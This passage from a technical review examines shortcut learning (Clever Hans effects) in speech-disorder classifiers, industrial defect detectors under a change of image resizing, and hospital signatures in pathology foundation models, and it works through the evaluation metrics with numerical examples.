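
Jouaiti and Ma overstate their results when they conclude that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" the full recordings across all the datasets. Across all three feature sets, silence did at least as well in 8 of 15 comparisons before noise reduction and in 3 of 15 after it. It never did so for NeuroVoz. Three of the eight cases were from UCLASS, where every speaker stutters and the classifier predicted the recording site instead of a diagnosis. The UCLASS scores show that the silence contains traces of the site, but not that any diagnosis depends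 on them.

The depression result is weaker than it looks. About three-quarters of the participants were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Classifiers scored 0.74 on both the full recordings and the silence, so perhaps neither contained much useful information.

TORGO has the most striking scores, but it has only 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people. The speech detector may also have missed some slurred or quiet speech, so the "silence" may have included signs of the disorder. However, an earlier study by Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi found that classifiers trained on TORGO often learned features of the recording environment. Noise reduction also lowered the wav2vec score for silence from 0.90 to 0.71, as expected if background noise was part of the cue.

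A good score on silence shows that a cue is available, but a classifier trained on full recordings might still rely on the speech. Jouaiti and Ma have indirect evidence on this from classifiers they trained on only the first second of each recording and tested on full recordings. In TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, that first second usually contains no speech from the participant. The classifiers scored 0.73 on TORGO and 0.75 on DAIC-WOZ. Something in the first second evidently continues through the rest of the recording, at least in TORGO, but this doesn't show what a classifier trained on full recordings would use.

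The cue seems to be in TORGO's recordings themselves, because a set of 88 hand-designed measures also scored 0.90 on their silence. The pretrained encoder, wav2vec, preserves the cue well enough for a classifier to use, but the audit doesn't show that wav2vec introduced it.

### Did cross-validation ever promise more?

Cross-validation estimates how well a classifier will do on new cases from the same distribution as the data. If the classifier does poorly elsewhere, that is arguably not a flaw in the method. Leinonen and colleagues consider random folds suitable when several hospitals develop a model for use in those same hospitals, but prefer leaving out whole sources when the model is meant for a hospital that has no training data.

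This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't cover every way people use the scores. Even if the distribution never changes, a classifier's average score can hide a false positive rate of 40% for one group of patients. People also take a rising score as evidence that a model is getting better at the intended task. Raimondi and colleagues argue that the published scores of cancer tools had improved for years mostly because the tools got better at exploiting the genes.

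The assumption of "the same distribution" may also be unrealistic. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify which of five sources an ECG came from, using the recording and the patient's age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always naming the largest source. This shows that a model could easily tell the sources apart, though not that a diagnostic model would use the differences between them.

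Cross-validation and held-out tests offer the least protection for a pretrained encoder. Developers publish encoders for others to use on data the developers have never seen, so there is no single distribution to test on. If a team cross-validates a classifier on its own hospital's scans, the result estimates how well that classifier works at that hospital, and the next team to download the encoder can't rely on that estimate.

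## How can a change of image resizing make a defect detector miss defects?

A factory that uses an anomaly detector rejects a product if its score exceeds a threshold. If part of the score comes from noise in the pixels, removing the noise lowers the score, and damaged products can fall below the threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues produced this failure by changing only the software step that shrinks the photographs. The share of defects their detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the new photographs were cleaner.

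Much of the drop in performance seems to have come from keeping the old threshold. It's less clear whether the detector also got worse at ranking damaged products above normal ones, which would be harder to fix.

### Three detectors from 2020

Some of the same researchers had already looked for Clever Hans effects in anomaly detection. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared three kinds of detector:

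- Kernel density estimation (KDE) scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared distances to the normal training images, much as D2Neighbors does.
- An autoencoder squeezes the image into a short list of numbers, rebuilds it from them, and uses the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image as the score.
- A deep one-class model runs the image through a pretrained network (VGG-16 for the product photographs) and measures how far the resulting features lie from the centre of the normal ones. The researchers tuned this model on a validation set that included some anomalies, so it had a little help from labels.

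They tested the detectors on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of alteration such as blur or added stripes, and on MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of 15 kinds of object and material. They knew which pixels were anomalous in both sets, so they could define a Clever Hans score, which is the detection accuracy (the AUC, from 0 to 100) minus the overlap between the detector's heatmap and the true defect (a cosine similarity, also from 0 to 100). The table gives some of the highest scores for MVTec AD, with the overlap calculated as accuracy minus score.

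| Detector | Category | Detection accuracy | Overlap | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| KDE | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |

The heatmaps explain some of these numbers. On a piece of wood with small holes, KDE responded mostly to the grain. On a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder responded to fine details near the edge, because it could rebuild the contamination more easily than the details.

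### Does the cosine overlap inflate the score?

A low overlap can mean that the detector relied on the wrong part of the image or on only a small part of the defect. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and the heatmap is spread evenly over only four of them. The cosine similarity is √(4/100) = 0.2, or 20 on the study's scale. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image also gets 20 if the defect covers 4% of it. The toothbrush result of 20.4 is compatible with either case, so the 76.0 could come from a detector that relies on one informative part of the defect or one that relies mostly on the rest of the image.

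The share of the heatmap inside the defect would have distinguished these cases, since it is 100% in the first and 4% in the second. The difference matters in practice because many networks respond more to edges than to flat areas. On digits with an added stripe, for example, the deep model responded to the stripe's edges and to where they met the digit. The researchers gave this a Clever Hans score of 59.7, although a model can reasonably detect a stripe by its edges.

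Subtracting from the detection accuracy also causes a problem. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50, so it gets a Clever Hans score of 50 if its heatmaps miss the defects entirely. KDE scored 53.7 on zippers, with a detection accuracy of only 61.4. It wasn't correct often enough for us to learn much about Clever Hans effects from its score.

The wood and bottle examples are better evidence than the scores because their heatmaps highlight specific features unrelated to the damage.

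Kauffmann and colleagues also averaged the three detectors' scores after putting them on a common scale. The combined detector was less accurate than the deep model but had a lower Clever Hans score. They expected it to generalise better but didn't test it under changed conditions. Part of the gain in overlap may come from heatmaps that cover more pixels.

### Why KDE drifts towards the average image

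KDE is supposed to compare a new image with the training images most like it. In practice it can end up comparing the new image with the average of all of them. The score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²),

where γ controls how strongly the nearest training images count. Each squared distance adds up thousands of pixel differences, and in such large sums much of the random variation cancels out. The distances from a new image to different training images therefore tend to be nearly equal relative to their size.

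Suppose three training images are at squared distances of 98, 100 and 102, and γ is 0.01. Their shares of the total are 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7%, so the nearest one hardly counts for more than the farthest. The soft minimum then behaves like an ordinary average, apart from a constant. For squared distances, the average over the training images is

(1/N) Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + (1/N) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − x̄‖²,

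where x̄ is the average training image. The last term is the same for every new image, so KDE ranks images by their distance from x̄.

This comparison works poorly for wood because the grain lies in a different place on each board. The grain mostly disappears from the average, so every new board differs from the average along all its stripes. The small holes add comparatively little to that difference.

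The approximation also requires γ times the differences between distances to be small, so high dimension alone isn't enough. With γ = 1, for example, the nearest of the three images above would have a share of 87%. The researchers chose the scale that best fitted held-out normal images, and the wood heatmaps suggest this choice left KDE close to the average-image case.

D2Neighbors has a similar score, but Kauffmann and colleagues set its γ so that the effective number of neighbours is a quarter of the training set. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 60 training images of toothbrushes and 267 of pills in MVTec AD, so the score still averages over a good many neighbours, effectively 15 for toothbrushes and about 67 for pills.

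### Splitting a distance by frequency

D2Neighbors did surprisingly well for a method that compares raw pixels. Its F1 score was about 0.9 or higher for five of the 15 categories: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The F1 score reflects both missed defects and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Kauffmann and colleagues used only these five categories in the experiment.

To find out what the score depended on, they added a "virtual layer" that converts an image into wave patterns of different fineness and then converts it back. The two conversions cancel out, so the detector's scores stay the same, but LRP can stop between them and assign relevance to the patterns. The conversion is the discrete cosine transform, whose patterns vₖ are at right angles to one another and have length one. A squared distance therefore splits exactly into one part per pattern:

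‖x − uⱼ‖² = Σₖ ⟨vₖ, x − uⱼ⟩²

An image with two pixels has two patterns. In the smooth pattern both pixels change in the same direction, and in the fine pattern they change in opposite directions. If a new image differs from a training image by 3 in the first pixel and 1 in the second, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The smooth pattern accounts for (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 of this distance and the fine pattern for (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 patterns per colour channel, and the researchers grouped these patterns into bands.

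The true defects showed up mostly in the middle bands. In the high bands, D2Neighbors responded to the bottle's border, the text on the capsules, specks on the pills, the wood grain and the toothbrush's individual bristles. Kauffmann and colleagues regard these features as mostly irrelevant to whether a product is damaged. The distinction is less clear for toothbrushes, because the damage can consist of thin bent bristles, which are also fine detail.

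### Changing the resizing

The photographs must be shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels before D2Neighbors compares them. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one original pixel for each pixel of the small image and discards the ones around it. If the surface has a fine texture, the pixels it keeps alternate irregularly between light and dark, and the small image looks speckled. Antialiased resizing averages nearby pixels first, so most of the speckle cancels out.

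Kauffmann and colleagues fitted the detectors to images resized by the nearest-neighbour method in OpenCV, a common image-processing library. To simulate deployment, they then tested the detectors on images resized with antialiasing in another library, Pillow. This could plausibly happen by accident, since a programmer who replaced one library with the other might not think of it as a change to the detector.

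They ran the same test on PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small regions of an image instead of whole images. PatchCore stores features uⱼ that a pretrained network extracts from normal regions. For each region k of a new image, it measures the distance from the region's features φₖ(x) to the closest stored match, and it uses the largest of these distances as the score: maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − uⱼ‖. Because only one region determines the score, faint noise across the image can't add up as it does in D2Neighbors.

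The table gives F1 before and after the switch. The last row gives the F1 from flagging every item as defective, calculated from the numbers of test images in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*.

| Detector | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors (ℓ2) | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors (ℓ1) | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.74 |
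| D2Neighbors (ℓ4) | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.85 |
| Flag everything | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

About three-quarters of PatchCore's total loss in performance comes from toothbrushes, a category with only 42 test images, 30 of them damaged. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that antialiasing weakens the thin bent bristles until the pretrained network no longer responds to them. If so, the detector lost part of the defect, which is a different problem from relying on an irrelevant cue. But the defect can't have vanished from the images, because a version of PatchCore fitted to blurred photographs scored 0.98 on toothbrushes after the same change of resizing.

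### Why the power in the distance matters

The three versions of D2Neighbors differ in how they add up pixel differences. The ℓ1 version adds their absolute values, the ℓ2 version their squares, and the ℓ4 version their fourth powers. A higher power gives more weight to a few large differences and less to many small ones.

Suppose a defect changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, and noise changes 50,000 pixels by 0.05 each.

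| Version | From the defect | From the noise | Defect's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2% |
| ℓ2 | 25 | 125 | 17% |
| ℓ4 | 6.25 | 0.31 | 95% |

Removing the noise would eliminate almost all of the ℓ1 score but hardly change the ℓ4 score. Consistent with this, average F1 fell most for ℓ1 (by 0.19), followed by ℓ2 (0.12) and ℓ4 (0.08).

But this order depends almost entirely on the capsules. They lay on a rough surface that produced noise throughout the image, and there ℓ1 lost 0.46 while ℓ4 lost 0.02. Across the other four categories, all three versions lost between 0.10 and 0.11 on average. On bottles and toothbrushes, ℓ1 had the highest F1 after the switch and ℓ4 the lowest. So the capsules support the explanation well, but the explanation doesn't predict which version will lose the least on a given product.

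### A lost ranking or an old threshold?

A change of image resizing can make a detector fail in two ways that look the same in a count of missed defects. The detector may no longer score damaged items higher than normal ones, in which case no threshold will work. Or all the scores may have dropped together, in which case the factory only needs to lower the threshold.

In an invented example, a detector rejects items that score above a threshold of 10. A damaged item gets 4 points from its defect and 8 from noise, so it scores 12 and is rejected. A normal item gets 7 points from noise and passes. Then a new resizing step removes most of the noise. The damaged item now gets 4 points from its defect and 1 from noise, so it scores 5 and passes, while the normal item scores 1. The damaged item still ranks above the normal one, and a new threshold of 3 would catch it.

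In the actual experiment, the noise wouldn't have fallen so far, because the detector still compared smooth new photographs with speckled training images. If half of the noise in each distance came from the training image, and smoothing cut the other half to an eighth, the noise would fall from 8 to 4.5 for the damaged item and from 7 to about 4 for the normal one. The damaged item would score 8.5, still below the threshold of 10, but a threshold of 6 would separate the two.

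Noise made up two-thirds of the damaged item's original score, but the defect accounted for 4 of the 5 points by which that item outscored the normal one. The noise mostly raised both scores by a similar amount, as a printed tag would if it appeared on every scan.

Kauffmann and colleagues say the detector missed more defects because losing the high frequencies lowers the anomaly score of every image. If so, the old threshold was too high for the new scores. They report F1 and missed defects after the change of resizing, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and would have shown whether the detector still ranked defective images above normal ones. They also don't say how they set the threshold.

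After the switch, the average F1 of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80. A threshold low enough to flag every item would have raised it to 0.88 (see the flag-everything row in the table), so a different threshold would have recovered at least two-thirds of the drop. For PatchCore, using the better of the old threshold and flagging everything in each category would have given an average of about 0.90, compared with 0.92 before the switch.

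The comparison with flagging everything shows that the fall in F1 is poor evidence of a damaged ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking was intact. It also suggests there may have been little real success on capsules and pills for noise to explain, since D2Neighbors originally did no better than flagging everything, or barely better, on these two products. In the 2020 study, which used different image processing, KDE had an AUC of only 56.2 on capsules and 69.1 on pills.

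The reported F1 scores and miss rates imply that D2Neighbors flagged nearly half of the normal items before the switch in resizing and roughly a third after it, if the rate was similar in each category. If all the anomaly scores fell, one would expect both fewer false alarms and more missed defects.

An outdated threshold is still a serious fault if nobody notices it, since the factory ships the damaged products either way. But it is easy to fix, because the factory only has to run some normal products through the new processing to see where their scores now lie. It doesn't need new examples of damage. It could even detect the change automatically, because most products are normal and their average score would suddenly drop. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* that most anomaly detectors could be used to detect drift in the data.

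### Newer tests under changed conditions

Baitieva and colleagues did measure AUC under changed conditions. They altered test photographs from three industrial collections with noise, blur, shadows, and changes of colour and perspective. They also used photographs of aircraft engine blades (the AeBAD collection) taken with different backgrounds, lighting or camera angles. The table shows four of the eight detectors they tested.

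| Detector | Three collections | Same, altered by software | Engine blades | Engine blades, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

An AUC of 48.6 is no better than guessing, so changes to the images can do much more harm than making a threshold obsolete. Real changes did less harm than the software alterations: the eight detectors lost between 1.6 and 17.1 points. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore held up relatively well because it doesn't use the network's first group of layers. This would fit the resizing result, since early layers tend to respond to fine detail.

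Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, found similar losses in detectors of "logical" anomalies, such as a missing part. For each test image, they chose at random whether to leave it unchanged, darken it or zoom out. Detectors that compare images with normal examples lost 9.7 to 34.1 points of AUC. Among the strongest, CSAD fell from 97.7 to 68.1 and SALAD from 96.4 to 62.3.

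The detectors may still have recognised the damage despite these drops. In the invented example, the damaged item scored higher than the normal one with both the old resizing (12 against 7) and the new one (5 against 1). But if half of the photographs were resized each way, a damaged item with a score of 5 would rank below a normal one with a score of 7. So when a test set mixes conditions, a shift in the level of the scores lowers the AUC. A factory with constantly changing light has this problem, which a single new threshold won't solve, but a factory that changes its software once doesn't have it.

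*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found a milder effect when it compared damaged and normal images only within the same lighting. It used MVTec AD 2, a newer collection that shows each product under several kinds of lighting. Underexposure lowered the AUC of two versions of one detector by 2.6 and 4.0 points compared with regular light, while overexposure did not lower it. Other lighting changes lowered it by between 1.7 and 6.7 points. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single training run, with as few as four normal images per product and lighting condition. They still suggest that a detector can keep much of its ability to rank damaged images above normal ones within a lighting condition.

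Comparisons between collections can exaggerate the effect of a change. *SPARC* (2026) cites an AUC of 99.1 for PatchCore on MVTec AD and 71.0 on the engine blades, but warns that the collections also differ in difficulty. That difference matters here, because in a test by Baitieva and colleagues, PatchCore reached only 71.9 on the blades with no change of conditions, and the change lowered its score by less than two points.

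MVTec AD 2 is a hard dataset for defect detectors even in ordinary light. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues report that the best detectors average below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well a detector marks the damaged regions. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, keeps the answers for part of the test data secret so that developers can't tune their detectors to them. *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition on this dataset, cites a 51.1% fall in AU-PRO for the detector MSFlow when the test images had mixed lighting.

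Changing the background can also lower a detector's score. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD with the same products and defects in front of random textures. Detectors scored 1.7 to 16 percentage points lower on this version, and their ranking sometimes changed.

The resizing experiment made products look less anomalous. *NFAD* (2026) describes the more familiar problem, where new lighting or a new camera angle makes normal products look strange and causes false alarms. Changes that add something unfamiliar tend to raise anomaly scores, while changes that remove noise tend to lower them. A factory that watches only for a rise in rejected products would miss the second kind of change.

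Developers are working on detectors that withstand such changes. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts detectors like PatchCore with a small amount of data from the new conditions. *NFAD* does not retrain the detector, but filters out variation that affects the whole image. Efe and Temizel instead train a classifier to tell normal images from copies with artificial defects. It scored 94.9 on unaltered images and 94.1 on their mixture of dark, zoomed-out and unaltered ones, but SALAD and CSAD scored 1.5 to 2.8 points higher on the unaltered images.

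## Do pathology models carry the hospital's signature into diagnoses?

They can, if hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the labelled data. Pathology encoders turn microscope images of tissue into representations, and the hospital can usually be identified from these. In controlled experiments, classifiers built on the representations make more mistakes as the correlation in their training data gets stronger. Accuracy tends to fall most with encoders that group images by hospital. It is much less clear how often this happens with ordinary clinical data.

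### How a slide gets its signature

In the resizing experiment, one change of software altered every photograph at once, whereas tissue images routinely differ from hospital to hospital. A biopsy has to be preserved, cut into thin slices and stained before a pathologist can examine it, and scanned before a computer can analyse it. The most common stain turns cell nuclei purple and most of the surrounding tissue pink, but the exact shades vary with the laboratory and the scanner. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of non-biological variation, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) adds surgical technique. The traces these leave in the images together make up a medical centre signature.

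The signature is often easy to see. In Camelyon, a public collection of lymph node tissue images from breast cancer patients, the images from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Nijmegen. Delzer and Bender found a similar color difference between hospitals in a related collection, with some producing pink slides and others purple, and describe how it could mislead a classifier. If one hospital mostly screens healthy people and another mostly treats breast cancer, a classifier trained on slides from both could learn to tell pink from purple and would appear to detect cancer.

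Pathology is a good field for studying how a flaw in an encoder spreads to the classifiers built on it. With the COVID-19 scans, researchers couldn't tell whether the encoder or the labelled data caused the errors, because a scan's source nearly determined its label. Public pathology collections, however, record each slide's hospital and diagnosis, and several hospitals contributed both healthy and diseased tissue. Researchers can therefore examine an encoder on equal numbers of slides from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, then deliberately unbalance the labelled data and observe how the classifier changes. They can also repeat this on more than twenty encoders that different teams built for the same task.

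### Counting neighbours

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced the first version of the Robustness Index. A whole slide is too large for most encoders, so developers cut it into small square patches and encode each one. To compute the index, de Jong and colleagues found the k patches with the most similar representations to each patch, using k = 50. They counted how many of these neighbours shared the patch's biological class and how many shared its medical centre, summed each count over all patches, and divided the first total by the second.

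Take a tumour patch from hospital A with these ten nearest neighbours:

| | Tumour | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 6 | 2 |
| Hospital B | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the patch's neighbours share its class and eight share its hospital, so the index is 7/8, or about 0.88. A value above 1 means that class affects which patches lie close together more than hospital does.

De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 patches from five kinds of cancer and five centres, with 20 of the 25 possible combinations present in equal numbers. On these patches, an encoder that recognised every cancer type and ignored the hospital would score about 4 on the index, because some neighbours would still share the hospital by chance. De Jong and colleagues suggest instead that the index would grow without limit for an encoder that ignored the hospital.

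The actual scores were far lower. Of the ten public pathology encoders tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Linear classifiers trained on the encoders' representations, including Virchow2's, identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. Virchow2 therefore encodes the hospital about as well as the others, but the hospital has less influence on the distances between its representations.

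The most direct evidence that the hospital causes errors comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among its closest training patches. When it mislabels a breast patch as colon, for example, the colon patches among that patch's neighbours are responsible. De Jong and colleagues checked where such misleading neighbours came from for breast and colon cancer, the two types with patches from all five centres. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the mislabelled patch. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest misleading neighbours.

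The two Phikon encoders were also the most accurate at recognising cancer types. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of this accuracy came from recognising the hospital, which could help because not every centre supplied every cancer type. The Greater Poland Cancer Center, for instance, supplied no liver or lung patches. They also don't mention keeping patches from the same slide together when they split the data. If a slide's patches were in both the training and test sets, a classifier could get both the hospital and the cancer type right by recognising the slide.

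A linear classifier can, in principle, give the hospital's signature little weight. To see whether it does, De Jong and colleagues compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The linear classifier was more likely to misclassify patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of the hospital. This is fairly weak evidence that the linear classifier relies on the signature, because some patches are hard for any classifier. A better test changes the labelled data and keeps the patches the same.

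### PathoROB and the change of scale

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published a larger benchmark, PathoROB, in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Nature Communications, June 2026) and applied it to 20 encoders. PathoROB has 99,392 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

PathoROB kept the name "Robustness Index" but changed the formula. The new index ignores neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, because they could be close for either reason, and neighbours that share neither. This leaves two kinds. SO neighbours have the same biology but come from another centre, and OS neighbours have other biology but come from the same centre. The index is

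RI = SO / (SO + OS),

again with the counts added up over all patches. In the example above, one neighbour is SO and two are OS, so the new index is 1/3, where the old one was 0.88.

The old index had no fixed upper limit and broke even at 1, while the new one runs from 0 to 1 and breaks even at 0.5. For the same neighbours, both indices always put an encoder on the same side of break-even, because neighbours that share both features add equally to the top and bottom of the old ratio. But those neighbours also pull the old ratio towards 1, which can make a strong hospital effect look mild. If the tumour patch had 60 such neighbours instead of six, the old index would be 61/62, or 0.98, and the new one would still be 1/3.

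*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the PathoROB scores of the 20 encoders as 0.463 to 0.877. A score of 0.877 means about seven SO neighbours for every OS neighbour, so it is not a decline from Virchow2's earlier 1.2, which was calculated with a different formula. The neighbourhood size also changed. PathoROB finds the k at which each encoder's neighbours best predict the biological class and uses the median of those values for all encoders. The old ratio is still in use, for example in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), with k = 25, so a quoted index is hard to interpret without its formula.

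BIFOLD, where several of PathoROB's developers are based, reports that linear probes could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy and that no encoder was fully robust. On a t-SNE map of Camelyon patches, Phikon-v2's representations split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split into tumour and healthy tissue before splitting by hospital. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital it had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

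The company Aignostics helped develop the benchmark and also cites it as evidence that its own encoder, Atlas 2, is robust, so it matters that a separate group has checked the results.

### A margin for every patch

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 encoders on PathoROB's data and found problems with the index. It counts neighbours regardless of their distance, and its single score for the whole dataset can hide a group of badly affected patches. It also leaves out any patch that has no SO or OS neighbour among its k nearest.

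The last problem is severe on Camelyon, where k was 11. About ten of the eleven nearest neighbours typically shared both the tissue type and the hospital, so they contributed nothing to the index. Only 10% to 46% of the 20,400 patches counted towards the score, and both the share and the patches themselves varied by encoder. The rule for choosing k makes this problem likely, because neighbours that share both features are the most helpful for predicting tissue type.

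Ignoring distances mattered much less. When Grisi and colleagues weighted each neighbour by its distance, no pathology encoder's score on Camelyon changed by more than 0.07, and the ranking stayed almost the same.

Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every patch its own score. It searches outward from the patch until it has found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are. If d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to the two groups, the margin is

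CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Suppose the matching tissue from the other hospital is at an average distance of 0.2 and different tissue from the same hospital is at 0.3. The margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so tissue type affects distance more than hospital does. If the two distances were swapped, the margin would be −0.2. Doubling all the distances doesn't change the margin, so it can fairly compare encoders whose representations are more or less spread out.

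The table shows results for six of the 20 encoders on Camelyon. The first two columns give the balanced accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers that predict tissue type (tumour or healthy) and hospital, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Encoder | Tissue | Hospital | Robustness Index | Patches it counts | Median CRoMa | Patches at or below zero | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
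| Virchow2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
| UNI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Hibou-L | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |

Across all 20 encoders, accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in identifying the hospital and from 0.93 to 0.99 in identifying the tissue. Every encoder therefore represents both, and the encoders differ mainly in which one affects distances more when the two conflict. The median margin was positive for 13 encoders and negative for seven, ranging from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH.

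Hibou-L is an extreme case. For a typical patch, more than 9,000 other patches were closer than the nearest one of the same tissue type from the other hospital. The nearest patch of a different tissue type from the same hospital ranked about 327th. A patch's nearest neighbours still predicted its tissue type correctly 97% of the time, because patches of the same tissue type from the same hospital were closer than either.

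CRoMa and the Robustness Index rank the encoders almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon), so someone who only wants to pick an encoder loses little by using the older measure. But whether an encoder counts as "dominated by the hospital" can depend on the measure, at least for encoders near the middle. Midnight-12k, MUSK, mSTAR and Prov-GigaPath all score below 0.5 on the Robustness Index, which puts them on the hospital's side, but have positive median margins under CRoMa.

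Camelyon is also the hardest of the three patch collections in the study. The medians ranged from −0.01 to 0.40 on the collection with four cancer types from four centres, and from 0.11 to 0.58 on the one with six kinds of oesophageal tissue. In the oesophageal collection, biology therefore outweighed the hospital signature for the typical patch with every encoder.

### Is the weak tail really about hospitals?

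In all three collections, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin for all 20 encoders. Grisi and colleagues conclude that no encoder is uniformly robust. An average can hide this, since Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin on Camelyon but CONCH has nearly twice as many patches at or below zero.

But a patch can have a negative margin even if the encoder ignores the hospital completely. If a tumour patch happens to look like healthy tissue, healthy patches from the same hospital will be closer to it than tumour patches from the other hospital, so its margin will be negative. Any encoder will have some patches like this if the tissue is sometimes ambiguous.

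The error rate on tissue gives a rough idea of how common ambiguous patches are. On Camelyon, Virchow2's neighbours predict the wrong tissue for about 1% of patches, while 13% have no positive margin, so ambiguous tissue probably explains only a small part of that 13%. On the collection with four cancer types, Midnight-12k's neighbours predict the wrong tissue for about 12% of patches and 14% have no positive margin, so most of that 14% could be patches that are hard to classify.

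Newer encoders have less negative margins in their worst cases. *croma*, the software repository for the margin, includes results for 25 pathology encoders. In the best of them, Mascaret, the worst tenth of margins averages −0.02 on Camelyon and +0.01 on the oesophageal tissue, but still −0.11 on the four cancer types. Mascaret is a version of Midnight-12k that its developers fine-tuned to be less sensitive to differences between hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) likewise reports a higher Robustness Index for every encoder after fine-tuning.

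### Linking hospital to diagnosis on purpose

A margin describes the encoder but doesn't show what a classifier built on it uses. PathoROB therefore trains classifiers on labelled data with progressively stronger links between hospital and diagnosis. The test data stay balanced, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis there. If accuracy falls as the link gets stronger, the classifier must have been using hospital information.

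The measure of the link is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete one):

V = √( χ² / (M · min(classes − 1, centres − 1)) )

M is the number of training examples. χ² is the sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count over all combinations of class and centre, where the expected count is the one we would see if class and centre were unrelated.

Suppose two hospitals each supply 50 slides, and half of the 100 slides show cancer. If hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, we would expect 25 slides in each of the four combinations. If hospital A supplied 40 of the cancer slides and hospital B 40 of the healthy ones, every count would differ from that by 15, giving χ² = 4 × 15²/25 = 36 and Cramér's V = √(36/100) = 0.6. In a balanced set like this one, the share of slides that don't fit the pattern (here, cancer slides from B and healthy slides from A) is (1 − V)/2,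 which is 20% in this example and 12.5% at V = 0.75.

By the same formula, the COVID-19 training scans had a V of about 0.76, counting the GitHub and NIH collections as the two centres. So values near the top of the range can occur in data that researchers assembled for other reasons.

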